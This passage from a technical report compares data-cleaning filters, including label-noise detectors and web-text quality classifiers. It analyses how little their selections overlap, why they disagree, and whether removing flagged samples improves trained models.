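Suppose one classifier keeps 8 of 100 pages and the other keeps 11, with 2 pages in common. Together they keep 17 different pages, so the overlap of the kept sets is 2 out of 17, or 12%. Both remove the other 83 pages, and 98 pages are removed by at least one classifier, so the overlap of the removed sets is 83 out of 98, or 85%.

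In general, if the classifiers keep shares $a$ and $b$ of the data and share $c$, the two Jaccard indices are

$$J_{\text{kept}}=\frac{c}{a+b-c}\qquad\qquad J_{\text{removed}}=\frac{1-a-b+c}{1-c}$$

With the estimated total of 65 million pages, $a$ is 8.0%, $b$ is 11.3% and $c$ is 1.8%. The kept sets then overlap by 10% and the removed sets by 84%. The 84% is little more than the 82% that two independent classifiers with these rates would reach. Kappa is the same for the kept sets and the removed sets, because it counts agreement on keeping and on removing together. Here it is about 0.10, which is weak agreement but more than the clothing filters had.

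### Rules against a classifier

Su and colleagues also checked whether rule-based filters delete the same text that a classifier rates poorly. They ran 1,804 billion tokens from 13 snapshots through a standard set of rules and a small language model that deletes text unlike Wikipedia and books. Of these tokens, 127 billion came from pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated high.

The rules deleted 23.5% of all tokens, including 18.1% of the highly rated ones and 23.9% of the others. If the classifier is right about quality, the rules did little better than random deletion. Filtering raised the share of highly rated text from 7.0% to just 7.5% and removed 23 billion highly rated tokens.

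Su and colleagues then trained language models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, with 73% of the tokens coming from the web text being tested. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the last column averages eight other tests.

| Treatment of the web text | MMLU | Average of other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules applied to everything | 54.1 | 60.9 |
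| No rules | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Rules applied only to text not rated high | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting the highly rated text gave the best MMLU score, by 2 points, though the average of the other tests hardly changed. The final version of the dataset uses this exemption. The main benefit was keeping more good text, and the differences in the last column are too small to rank the three treatments.

Rules agree better with each other than with the classifier. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several filters to a sample of Common Crawl. A test for English kept 28.2% of the tokens, a test for repetition kept 45.3%, and a test for common English words such as "the" and "with" kept 50.4%. If these tests were independent, 6.4% of the tokens would pass all three. A longer set of rules that includes all three kept 13%, so at least twice as many tokens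 pass all three tests as would by chance. Two of the tests look for English, which must explain some of the overlap.

Mohri and colleagues also found that filtering stopped helping when models were large enough and trained for long enough. They compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss on separate, cleaner text. Small models did better with filtering. The result applies when training is limited by the amount of text rather than by computing power, which is seldom true of a whole Common Crawl archive today.

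### Combining the classifiers

If two classifiers pick different good pages, a curator can keep the pages that either one picks. Su and colleagues combined the DCLM classifier with two of their own, trained on scores from different language models. They left out the FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons. For each classifier, they ranked the pages and divided them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19 from lowest-ranked to highest. A page's final score was the highest of its three group numbers, so a page needed a high ranking from only one classifier to score well.

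| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Trained on Mixtral's scores | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Trained on Nemotron's scores | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| DCLM and the last two combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The combined classifier kept more than twice as much text as DCLM alone, and the models trained on that text scored about the same or slightly better, so the text that only some of the classifiers rated high did no visible harm. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a later version of the dataset, for which Nvidia used the same recipe and added newer snapshots.

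In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested combinations more directly. They started with 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text and used two classifiers, one of them DCLM's, and two simpler filters that measure how hard a page is to read and how many tokens it produces per character. They combined these in five ways, each adjusted to keep about 10 trillion tokens, and trained three small models for each combination.

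Their preferred rule keeps a page if either classifier accepts it and at least one of the simpler filters does too. It scored 51.66 on average, against 50.74 for the text they started from. Requiring both classifiers to accept a page gave 51.29, and the other three combinations scored between 51.06 and 51.19. The standard deviations ran from 0.05 to 0.53, so the ranking of the combinations is uncertain, but there is no sign that requiring the classifiers to agree helps. In a larger test with seven-billion-parameter models, the preferred rule scored 63.09, a rule requiring both simpler filters to agree scored 62.65, and the starting text scored 61.05.

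The choice of classifier also affects what a model becomes good at. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results than training on DCLM's selection on MMLU and other knowledge tests, but worse results on two tests of common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two on most tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), replacing only DCLM's classifier with an in-house one made training on English web text 1.35 times as efficient.

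### How closely quality scores match

More recent studies compare scores instead of removal sets, and they also find modest agreement. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, ranked websites by the share of their pages that passed the GneissWeb filter and by other classifiers' scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With about five sampled pages per site, random variation limits the correlation to about 0.9.

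The Nemotron-CC classifiers scored 0.53 to 0.54, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.29, and DCLM scored −0.06. The DCLM result is surprising because the GneissWeb filter includes DCLM's classifier. Language is a likely reason. GneissWeb starts from English pages, but Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. The classifier therefore mostly measured something other than quality when it was applied to a mixture of languages.

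*Edu-QuRating* (2026) introduces six scores for different aspects of educational text, such as how engaging a lesson is. Their correlations with the FineWeb-Edu score ranged from 0.04 to 0.33, and all six together explained 23% of its variation. The pages tested had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, so their FineWeb-Edu scores varied less, which probably lowered these figures.

A filter's decision can also change when a page is rewritten in a different style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia and scored them again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The classifier excluded about 7% of all the pages tested in their original form but accepted them after the rewrite. Some of the disagreement between classifiers must therefore reflect formatting, which is a poor guide to a page's content.

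### All the cases against chance

The table below compares the published overlaps with those expected from independent filters. Only the results for the clothing photographs and for the neighbour vote against out-of-fold prediction compare a data-centric filter directly with a learning-centric one. The figures for the two web classifiers depend on the estimate of 65 million pages. Kappa cannot be high when two filters remove very different shares of the data, and for the rules and the FineWeb-Edu classifier it could not have exceeded 0.05.

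| Data and filters | Share chosen by each filter | Chosen by all | Expected by chance | Ratio | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing photographs: Docta and EarlyStopCE, removed | 26.4%, 25.0% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| Apps: neighbour vote and out-of-fold prediction, removed | 26.7%, 30.4% | 14.9% | 8.1% | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| Apps: Isolation Forest and either of the other two, removed | 5.0%, 42.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
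| Apps: all three detectors, removed | 26.7%, 30.4%, 5.0% | 0.87% | 0.41% | 2.15 | – |
| Web text: FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, kept | 8%, 11% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Web text: FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, removed | 92%, 89% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Web text: rules and FineWeb-Edu, removed | 23.5%, 93.0% | 22.2% | 21.8% | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Web text: three rules, kept | 28.2%, 45.3%, 50.4% | at least 13% | 6.4% | at least 2.0 | – |

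## Why do the two methods choose different samples?

The two methods remove different samples partly because they make different mistakes, which can happen even if both are good at finding wrong labels. On the clothing photographs, this isn't enough to explain the result unless one of the filters was no better than random deletion, so it also matters what each filter responds to, where it sets its cut-off and how much its choices vary from run to run.

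### How much can two imperfect filters agree?

Let $n$ be the noise rate. Filter 1 has recall $r_1$ and false-positive rate $f_1$, so it marks a share $q_1=n r_1+(1-n)f_1$ of the data, and filter 2 marks $q_2=n r_2+(1-n)f_2$. Assume that their mistakes are unrelated. That means that once we know whether a sample is noisy, knowing that filter 1 marked it doesn't change the probability that filter 2 marks it too. The overlap is then

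$$\text{overlap}=n\,r_1r_2+(1-n)\,f_1f_2$$

The chance overlap is $q_1q_2$. Subtracting it and collecting terms gives

$$\text{overlap}-q_1q_2=n(1-n)(r_1-f_1)(r_2-f_2)$$

The difference $r-f$ measures how much more likely a filter is to mark a noisy sample than a good one. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that marks samples at random.

The detector from the start of the report marked 250 of 1,000 photographs and caught 150 of the 200 noisy ones, so its recall is 0.75 and its false-positive rate is 0.125. If a second detector has the same rates but makes unrelated mistakes, both will mark about 112 of the noisy photographs and 12 or 13 of the good ones, or 125 in total. That is twice the 62.5 expected by chance but only half of each removal set, and the Jaccard index is 0.33.

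Agreement stays low until both detectors are very good. In the next table, 20% of the labels are wrong and both detectors mark exactly 20% of the samples, so each detector's precision equals its recall.

| Precision and recall of each detector | Share of data marked by both | Jaccard index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (random marking) | 4.0% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.19 |
| 70% | 10.3% | 0.34 |
| 80% | 13.0% | 0.48 |
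| 90% | 16.3% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 20.0% | 1.00 |

Agreement also falls when noise is rare. If only 40 of the 1,000 photographs were noisy, two detectors with a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.125 would each mark 150 photographs, with about 37 in common, for a Jaccard index of 0.14. The detectors have the same error rates as before, but most of the photographs they mark are now good ones, which they choose independently.

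If one filter is uninformative, with $r_2=f_2$, the right-hand side is zero however good the other filter is. So if the filters' mistakes are unrelated, a chance-level overlap shows that at least one filter is uninformative.

The two methods' mistakes are often related, because both kinds of filter tend to delete hard examples, and this pushes the overlap above what the formula gives. On the phone apps, the share of the data flagged by both the neighbour vote and out-of-fold prediction was almost 7 percentage points higher than chance would produce. If their mistakes were unrelated, $(r_1-f_1)(r_2-f_2)$ would have to be at least 0.27 whatever the noise rate, since $n(1-n)$ is never larger than 0.25. Two fairly good detectors could produce that much overlap, but so could two poor ones that make the same mistakes, which is possible here because both detectors compared each app's label with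 the same 47 features.

### What the formula implies for the clothing photographs

The overlap on the clothing photographs was 0.38 points below chance. We need Docta's recall and false-positive rate to see what this implies about EarlyStopCE. Those were about 64% and 15%, if Docta alone caused the fall in noise from 22.2% to 10.7%.

Liu and colleagues credit the fall to their "auto-curation", which could also mean both filters together. That is unlikely, because they report 79% agreement with the human checkers, which is close to the 80% or so expected from Docta alone. Both filters together would have matched the checkers' judgments on only about 65% of the photographs. The two filters kept 54.85% of the photographs, and if 10.7% of those were noisy, the noisy photographs they removed made up 16.3% of all the photographs and the good ones they kept made up 49%.

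Now suppose that EarlyStopCE had been as good as Docta, with unrelated mistakes. The expected overlap would be

$$0.0659+0.222\times0.778\times0.49\times0.49\approx0.107$$

or 10.7% of the data. The Jaccard index would be 0.26 and Cohen's kappa about 0.22. So two filters of this quality would have disagreed about roughly three-quarters of the photographs that either one removed, and imperfect detection alone accounts for most of the disagreement in the headline figures. It does not account for the drop from 10.7% to 6.21%.

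Solving the formula for EarlyStopCE gives

$$r_2-f_2=\frac{0.0621-0.0659}{0.222\times0.778\times0.49}\approx-0.045$$

Since EarlyStopCE removed 25% of the data, its recall would be about 21.5% and its false-positive rate 26%. Its precision would be 19%, worse than the 22.2% expected from random deletion. Precision this low is possible if the filter ignored the given label, as one reading of its pseudocode suggests.

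The other possibility is that the mistakes were related in an unusual way, with each filter tending to keep the good photographs that the other removed. In the extreme case, the filters removed none of the same good photographs, so all 62 shared removals per 1,000 photographs were noisy. If Docta removed 64% of the noisy photographs that EarlyStopCE removed, EarlyStopCE must have removed about 96 noisy photographs per 1,000, a precision of 38%.

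A precision above 38% is possible only if the two filters also caught different noisy photographs. At most, EarlyStopCE caught all of the noisy photographs that Docta missed, about 79 per 1,000, plus the 62 that both removed, which makes 141 of its 250 deletions.

| Assumption about the two filters | Noisy photographs among EarlyStopCE's 250 deletions per 1,000 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes unrelated throughout | 48 | 19% |
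| Unrelated on noisy photographs, no good photograph removed by both | 96 | 38% |
| None | 0 to 141 | 0% to 56% |

The published figures therefore can't decide between a useless second filter and one slightly more precise than Docta.

### Wrong labels, odd inputs and rare samples

Samples can be difficult for different reasons, and different methods detect different kinds of difficulty. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) divides difficult samples into three groups. A mislabelled sample is an ordinary input with the wrong label, like the cardigan labelled "sweater". An outlier is an input that doesn't belong in the data, like the chart of washing instructions. An atypical sample belongs in the data and has the right label but is rare, like the white sweater folded on a shelf. Mislabelling changes $P(y\mid x)$, the chance of a label given the picture, but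 not $P(x)$, the distribution of pictures. Outliers have $P(x)=0$ in the data that the model is meant to handle, and atypical samples have a small but positive $P(x)$. A curator would usually delete the outlier and keep the atypical sample, or even collect more like it.

The team altered samples in eight ways, including random and human-like label errors, added image noise, unrelated pictures and unusual zooms. Most of the experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 because both have very few label errors of their own. In more than 14,000 runs, the team tested how well 13 scoring methods found the altered samples. No method was always best, and the ranking depended on the kind of alteration. Scores based on the network's confidence during training did consistently well. A score based on distance in the embedding did very well on human-like label errors, but the team recommends distance-based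 methods mainly for finding changes in the inputs. Methods of the same type did not differ significantly.

This suggests that the type of method affects which samples a curator finds more than the choice of method within a type does. The evidence is indirect, though, because all 13 methods can be added to an ordinary training run, and the study doesn't compare a strictly data-centric filter with a learning-centric one. The altered samples in a given run also nearly always had the same kind of difficulty, while real datasets mix several kinds.

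The phone apps show the difference on real data. Models trained only on the apps that out-of-fold prediction or the neighbour vote had marked ranked the test apps backwards. A model trained on Isolation Forest's choices had an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.68 when Dobles Montalvan and colleagues raised the marked share from 5% to 20%. Training on every app that any of the three detectors had marked gave AUCs in between, 0.39 with Isolation Forest at 5% and 0.53 with it at 20%. Isolation Forest was therefore finding unusual apps whose labels fit their features in the usual way, while the other two were finding apps whose labels conflict with their features, which explains why its choices overlapped with theirs only by chance.

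Some researchers deliberately choose detectors that will disagree with each other. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) combines eight because each defines a suspicious label differently. Some mark samples whose label gets a low out-of-fold probability. Another marks samples whose label differs from the prediction of a 15-nearest-neighbour classifier. Two look for outliers without using labels, and another spreads labels through a graph of similar samples and measures how far each label differs from the result.

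Learning-centric scores put wrong labels and hard examples on the same scale. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) scores each sample by the length of the difference between the network's probabilities and the label, called EL2N. The paper discards easy, low-scoring samples to shrink the dataset, whereas a cleaning filter discards high-scoring ones. On CIFAR-10, discarding the lowest-scoring half slightly improved test accuracy. Leaving out a small number of the highest-scoring samples also raised accuracy, and the gain was larger when wrong labels had been added. So the wrong labels were concentrated at the very top of the scale, just above the hard examples that the network learned most from. A filter that deletes the top quarter will delete many of both.

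A neighbour vote also deletes good samples, but only those whose neighbours in the embedding have mixed labels, whether or not they are hard for a network to learn. The two filters can therefore delete different parts of the good data, as the second row of the table above requires.

Duplicates may also have led the two filters to remove different clothing photographs. Even after near-duplicates were removed, about half of the images appeared under more than one query. Many of these queries presumably name the same garment in another colour or material, so the copies share a garment label. Copies also have almost identical embeddings, so they are each other's nearest neighbours.

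Suppose six sweater searches return the same picture of a cardigan, so all six copies are labelled "sweater". Each copy then has the other five among its ten neighbours, and if the remaining five are real cardigans, its SimiFeat score is 0.71. A single copy surrounded by ten real cardigans would score 0. Docta would probably keep all six copies. A network trained for two epochs would have learned from six wrong labels and tens of thousands of correctly labelled cardigans, so if EarlyStopCE uses the probability of the given label, it would probably delete all six. Liu and colleagues did not check for this effect, but it would make the two filters catch different noisy photographs. Running both filters again and grouping the copies could test for it.

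### Cut-offs

Docta estimated its cut-off from the data, while Liu and colleagues fixed EarlyStopCE's in advance. Different cut-offs limit agreement because the Jaccard index of two removal sets can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. That limit is 0.19 for Isolation Forest and the neighbour vote on the apps. It is 0.95 for the clothing filters, so the difference in totals explains almost none of their disagreement.

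How each filter spread its deletions over the garment types could matter more. Docta sets a separate quota for each label, while EarlyStopCE applies one threshold to all of them. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sweaters and T-shirts. Docta deletes 40% of the sweaters and 12% of the T-shirts, and EarlyStopCE deletes 15% and 35%, so they delete 26% and 25% of the data overall. If their choices are independent within each label, both filters delete the same 6% of the sweaters and 4.2% of the T-shirts, or 5.1% of the data. Two filters with the same overall rates would share 6.5% by chance if their choices were independent across the whole dataset. Differences between labels can therefore push the overlap below chance even if the filters' choices within each label are unrelated. Liu and colleagues do not report deletions by garment type.

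A learning-centric filter doesn't need a fixed quota. After two epochs on CIFAR-10, the label-swap audit marked a share of images within 1.7 percentage points of the true noise rate, for both networks that Li and colleagues tested and at every noise level from 0% to 58%. On web photographs of food, however, it marked far too many images.

Removing the same number of samples doesn't mean removing the same ones. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues varied the number of neighbours in their vote from 5 to 50, and the vote marked about 27% of the apps every time. But deleting the marked apps lowered the AUC by 0.0048 with five neighbours and by 0.0131 with 50. Since about the same amount of data was lost, the vote must have marked different apps.

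Detectors also differ in how well they work even when they mark the same share of samples as noisy. In a benchmark by Pickler and colleagues that kept this share equal, no method was best on all datasets. The results depended on the kind of noise, the number of classes, the network and the length of training.

### Scores and features

Two scores can rank photographs differently even when they come from the same network at the same point in training. Suppose the network gives a photograph labelled "sweater" a probability of 0.3 for sweater and 0.6 for cardigan. It gives a second photograph with the same label 0.3 for sweater and spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other 11 garment types. The loss is 1.2 for both, but the margin is −0.69 for the first and +1.55 for the second. A filter that ranks by loss therefore scores them equally, while one that ranks by margin marks the first as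 suspicious and the second as fairly safe, because "sweater" is still the network's best guess for the second.

Other scores look different but are equivalent. Pickler and colleagues point out that the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, always ranks samples with the same label in the same order as the loss, so using both gives a curator no extra information about how to rank those samples.

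The clothing filters also use different features. Docta's encoder, probably CLIP, was not trained on the suspect labels. EarlyStopCE's network trained on them for two epochs, so its features began to adapt to the garment types and to some of the label errors.

Changing only the features can change the removal set a good deal. Zhu and colleagues found this when they swapped SimiFeat's encoder, and Li and colleagues found it when they ran a neighbour vote on the features of a network that was learning the wrong labels. To separate the effect of the features from that of the method, someone would have to run the neighbour vote on the embeddings of EarlyStopCE's own network and compare the result with both removal sets. None of the three teams, led by Liu, Zhu and Li, did this on the clothing photographs.

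### The same method, run twice

A network starts training from random weights and takes the samples in random order, so a filter that trains a network will not mark exactly the same samples each time. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They trained a small image network 40 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and computed a range of difficulty scores in each run, including the average loss and the area under the margin.

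In one test, which resembles what a curator does, the team averaged a score over five runs, split the images at the median into an easy half and a hard half, and repeated this with five other runs. Depending on the score, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves. The median image moved up or down the ranking by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. The 95% confidence intervals extended to between 10% and 40%.

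If 5% of the images change sides between runs, the two hard halves have a Jaccard index of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.9. If 20% do, the figures are 0.67 and 0.6. So two runs of the same score agree much better than the two clothing filters did (−0.02), or than the neighbour vote and out-of-fold prediction did on the apps (0.33). Variation between runs can explain only part of the disagreement unless EarlyStopCE was much less stable than the scores in this experiment.

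Random variation between runs may have affected Liu and colleagues' results more than Kwok and colleagues', because Liu and colleagues used a single run and Kwok and colleagues averaged five. Scores also varied more between runs for hard images than for easy ones, and a cleaning filter's cutoff falls among the hard ones. But the scores of hard images are also further apart, which makes their order more stable, so the net effect at a 25% cut is unclear. EarlyStopCE, however, started from pretrained weights, and two runs that start from the same weights probably differ less than two that start from random ones.

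EarlyStopCE also scores samples only once, after two epochs, and such snapshot scores are less stable than scores that use many epochs. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from five single runs with their five-run average. Two snapshot scores, EL2N and entropy, had lower rank correlations with the average than scores that use many epochs. Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N over ten runs because scores from a single network worked less well. In the tests by Seedat and colleagues, the most stable scores were those based on a network's outputs throughout training and the one based on distance.

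Cho and colleagues propose a score computed for each sample over windows of ten epochs. It multiplies 1 minus the mean probability of the given label by how much that probability fluctuates. Even when they stopped at epoch 30 of a 200-epoch schedule, scores from single runs correlated at about 0.95 with the average. The score can also remove wrong labels early. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels replaced at random, keeping the half of the data with the highest scores left only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled images. Mislabelled images mostly scored low because the probabilities of their given labels were low and hardly moved, though random label errors are the easy case.

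### Changing the network

A filter's choices also depend on the kind of network. Kwok and colleagues trained two well-known designs, ResNet and VGG, in several widths and depths, 20 times each, and tested whether each image's average difficulty differed between designs. For many images, it differed by more than chance variation between runs could explain. The differences were larger between ResNet and VGG than between a shallow and a deep ResNet. The difficulty scores of the eight most sensitive images were enough to tell whether a ResNet or a VGG had produced them, without any errors for most types of score.

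Other results suggest more agreement. Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from one network to choose training data for another, and this worked about as well. Seedat and colleagues found similar results with a small network and a much larger one. Kwok and colleagues themselves found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores, and that any two averaged scores had a rank correlation above 0.6.

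Both sets of results can be true, because two networks may rank a dataset in broadly the same order and still disagree about many images close to a cut-off. A filter depends only on which side of the cut-off each image falls. Combining scores did not remove the instability either. When Kwok and colleagues used the shared dimension as a score, it varied between runs about as much as the other scores.

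The shared dimension also suggests that learning-centric filters should agree with each other fairly well, since all the scores in that comparison came from trained networks. The comparison did not include a neighbour vote on pretrained embeddings, so it is not evidence that learning-centric filters would agree with one.

### Changing the formatting

A filter with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can depend on features unrelated to the input's quality. For example, Wikipedia-style rewrites changed some of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decisions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a large language model restructure 100,000 pages, with instructions to keep the information and change only its presentation, then scored the original and rewritten pages from 0 to 5 with three classifiers.

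| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages accepted only after the rewrite, at a threshold of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for the FineWeb-Edu classifier is about 7% in the paper's summary and 6% in its detailed results. If the classifier normally accepts about 8% of pages, the same share as it accepted of the text in the earlier comparison on web pages, the rewrite nearly doubles the number accepted. The Jaccard index between the sets accepted before and after the rewrite would then be little more than 0.5, although the classifier and the information on the pages are the same.

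The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 topic areas tested. Some of the rise may reflect real improvement, because removing menus and putting the text in order may make a page more useful for training, and language models don't always follow an instruction to leave the content alone.

Part of the problem comes from the language model whose scores the FineWeb-Edu classifier learned to imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked three people to rate each of 100 pages by the same instructions the model had been given, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked the pages whose classifier scores changed most after the rewrite, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

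## Which filter finds more real errors, and does removing them improve the model?

No study here answers the question directly, so the evidence comes from partial tests. A direct answer requires knowing which labels are wrong, to rank the filters, and retraining the model on the data each filter keeps, to see whether removal helps. Few studies do both, and most of those compare filters of the same kind. Pickler and colleagues, for example, left out neighbour votes on pretrained features because they wanted no information from outside the dataset. Liu and colleagues scored both kinds on the clothing photographs, but they left out EarlyStopCE and didn't retrain the model after each filter.

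### Satellite images with planted errors

Kröber and colleagues ran the fullest of these tests. They used two sets of aerial and satellite images, UCMerced and EuroSAT, which had almost no label errors. They flipped 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels, filtered the images, retrained a network on what was left and tested it on images with correct labels. They used uniform noise and two kinds of class-dependent noise. In the harder class-dependent kind, about three-quarters of the possible confusions never occurred, so the errors were concentrated in a few wrong classes. They ran each of the 24 resulting settings three times.

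The filters were confident learning, the area under the margin (AUM) and TopoFilter. TopoFilter links each image to its nearest neighbours and, for each label, keeps the largest connected group. It then drops images from that group if too many of their neighbours have other labels. The filtering starts at the tenth epoch and repeats every five epochs, and the network trains only on the images that are kept. TopoFilter compares neighbours, but it is learning-centric because its features come from the network that is learning the suspect labels. The other two filters also rely on such a network, so we can't tell from this test whether a data-centric filter would have done better.

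The table counts the settings in which each filter was best and worst.

| Measure | TopoFilter (best / worst) | AUM (best / worst) | Confident learning (best / worst) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 12 / 5 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 |
| Recall | 13 / 1 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 23 |
| Noise left after filtering | 12 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 2 / 22 |
| Accuracy after retraining | 11 / 9 | 9 / 8 | 4 / 7 |

TopoFilter was usually the best at finding errors, and confident learning nearly always found the fewest. The ranking also depended on the dataset, as AUM often had the best precision on UCMerced but had the worst on EuroSAT. The filters ranked differently on accuracy after retraining, where TopoFilter was best in 11 settings and worst in 9. Confident learning seldom ranked first, but it also ranked last least often.

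Retraining on the filtered images raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points at 10% noise, 11.2 at 30%, 15.5 at 50% and 4.1 at 70%. At 10% noise, the wrong labels had lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so filtering recovered about 70% of the loss. Kröber and colleagues did not include a random-removal control, but random removal would leave the noise rate unchanged. In the label-swap audit, it changed accuracy by less than two points.

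At 70% noise, when the errors were spread over many classes, TopoFilter and AUM caught nearly all of them but also deleted so many good images that sometimes less than 10% of the training set was left. For EuroSAT, 10% is about 200 images, since the researchers used 2,700 images and trained on 80% of them. Confident learning kept more images and raised accuracy in these settings.

When the errors were concentrated in a few classes, the filters hardly reduced the noise, and accuracy mostly fell. This happens because a wrong label can then be more common than the right one. If 70% of sweaters have a wrong label and the errors are spread evenly over the other 11 of the 12 garment types, each wrong type gets 6.4% of the sweaters, and "sweater", at 30%, is still the most common label. If the errors go to only two types, each gets 35%, and the network learns a wrong label as the usual one.

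### Planted errors and real ones

Detectors can score almost perfectly on planted errors. *SELECT* (2025) tests them on 892,000 images of printed words after corrupting half of the labels. A version of confident learning adapted to text reached an F1 score of 95.8%, and the paper's own method reached 98.5%. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), which trains a detector on program-inserted errors, notes that such errors probably don't cover every kind found in real data.

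Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, built a test from real annotation errors. An object detection network draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. The researchers had people re-annotate four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object, and compared the results with the original annotations. Most of the errors were missing boxes. In Pascal VOC they found 3,654 missing boxes, 2,210 badly placed ones and only 52 with the wrong class. In KITTI they counted 63,348 objects, while the original annotators had marked 39,597.

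They then ran three published detectors and a simple baseline. The baseline takes every object that a network sees but the annotators did not mark, and ranks these objects by the network's confidence. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Dataset | Confidence ranking (baseline) | Loss inspection | ObjectLab | MetaDetect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 34.2 | 26.0 | 29.7 | 28.1 |
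| COCO | 43.5 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| KITTI | 59.3 | 22.9 | 36.9 | 24.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 44.1 | 9.6 | 25.7 | 36.1 |

The baseline scored highest on every dataset. All the scores are optimistic, because each method was scored at the threshold that gave its highest F1, which a curator can't find without verified annotations. Loss inspection, the method closest to small-loss selection, scored lowest on all four datasets, but it ran on a different network from the others, so the loss may not be the cause of its low scores.

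The baseline used Grounding DINO, a network that looks for objects matching a text description. Its average precision, a standard score for object detectors, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 on KITTI when the researchers tested it against the new annotations. The scores of three networks trained on the original annotations fell from between 65 and 79 to about 27. Part of that drop comes from regions that the original annotators had chosen to ignore. But networks trained on incomplete annotations also learn to miss the objects those annotations leave out, so a filter based on such a network would presumably miss those errors.

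Penquitt and colleagues didn't run the detectors on planted errors in the same pictures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. SimiFeat's results on Pascal VOC allow a closer comparison. Its F1 was about 0.95 when labels were randomly flipped, but without planted errors, only 63 of the thousands of objects it marked were mislabelled, a precision of at most 3.5%. Some of that difference arises because real errors are rare. Even a detector that caught all 63 and wrongly marked 1% of the correctly labelled objects would have a precision of only 13%.

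Gains from retraining also tend to be modest on real labels. Deleting the images marked by the label-swap audit raised accuracy by about two points on web-labelled food photographs, and none of the deletions raised the AUC on the phone apps.

### Cleaner data or more data

Deletion raises the average quality of the labels but leaves fewer of them. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out the effect of this exchange for simple models. One of their results concerns a model that predicts a number by learning $d$ weights from $n$ samples. The labels have random errors with variance $\sigma^2$. They also have a systematic error, because whoever made them used slightly wrong weights, at a squared distance $c^2$ from the true ones. If a curator keeps a share $p$ of the samples without looking at their labels, the model's test error approaches

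$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{pn-d}+c^2$$

when $d$ and $n$ are large, more than $d$ samples remain, and training uses almost no regularisation. The first term is the cost of having few samples, since random errors then average out less well. With 200 weights and 10,000 samples, it is $0.02\sigma^2$ if the curator keeps everything, $0.04\sigma^2$ with half of the samples, $0.25\sigma^2$ with a tenth and $2\sigma^2$ with only 300 samples. The second term doesn't depend on $p$. Deleting samples without regard to their labels therefore makes this model worse and does nothing about systematic errors.

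A filter that finds wrong labels would also lower $\sigma^2$. By the same formula, deleting half of these 10,000 samples would help only if it cut the variance of the remaining errors by slightly more than half. This is a rough guide, because choosing samples by their labels also changes which kinds of sample remain.

The main theory covers binary classification. Each sample is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its true label depends on which side of a boundary it lies. The labeller uses a boundary tilted away from the true one, and the curator uses a third boundary. The share of wrong labels is the tilt angle divided by 180 degrees, so a tilt of 36 degrees gives 20% noise. Only samples between the labeller's boundary and the true one are mislabelled, so the noise is instance-dependent, and most of it falls on hard examples.

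Dohmatob and colleagues compare two kinds of rule:

- A label-agnostic rule looks only at a sample's distance from the curator's boundary. "Keep hard" keeps the samples close to it, and "keep easy" keeps the ones far away.
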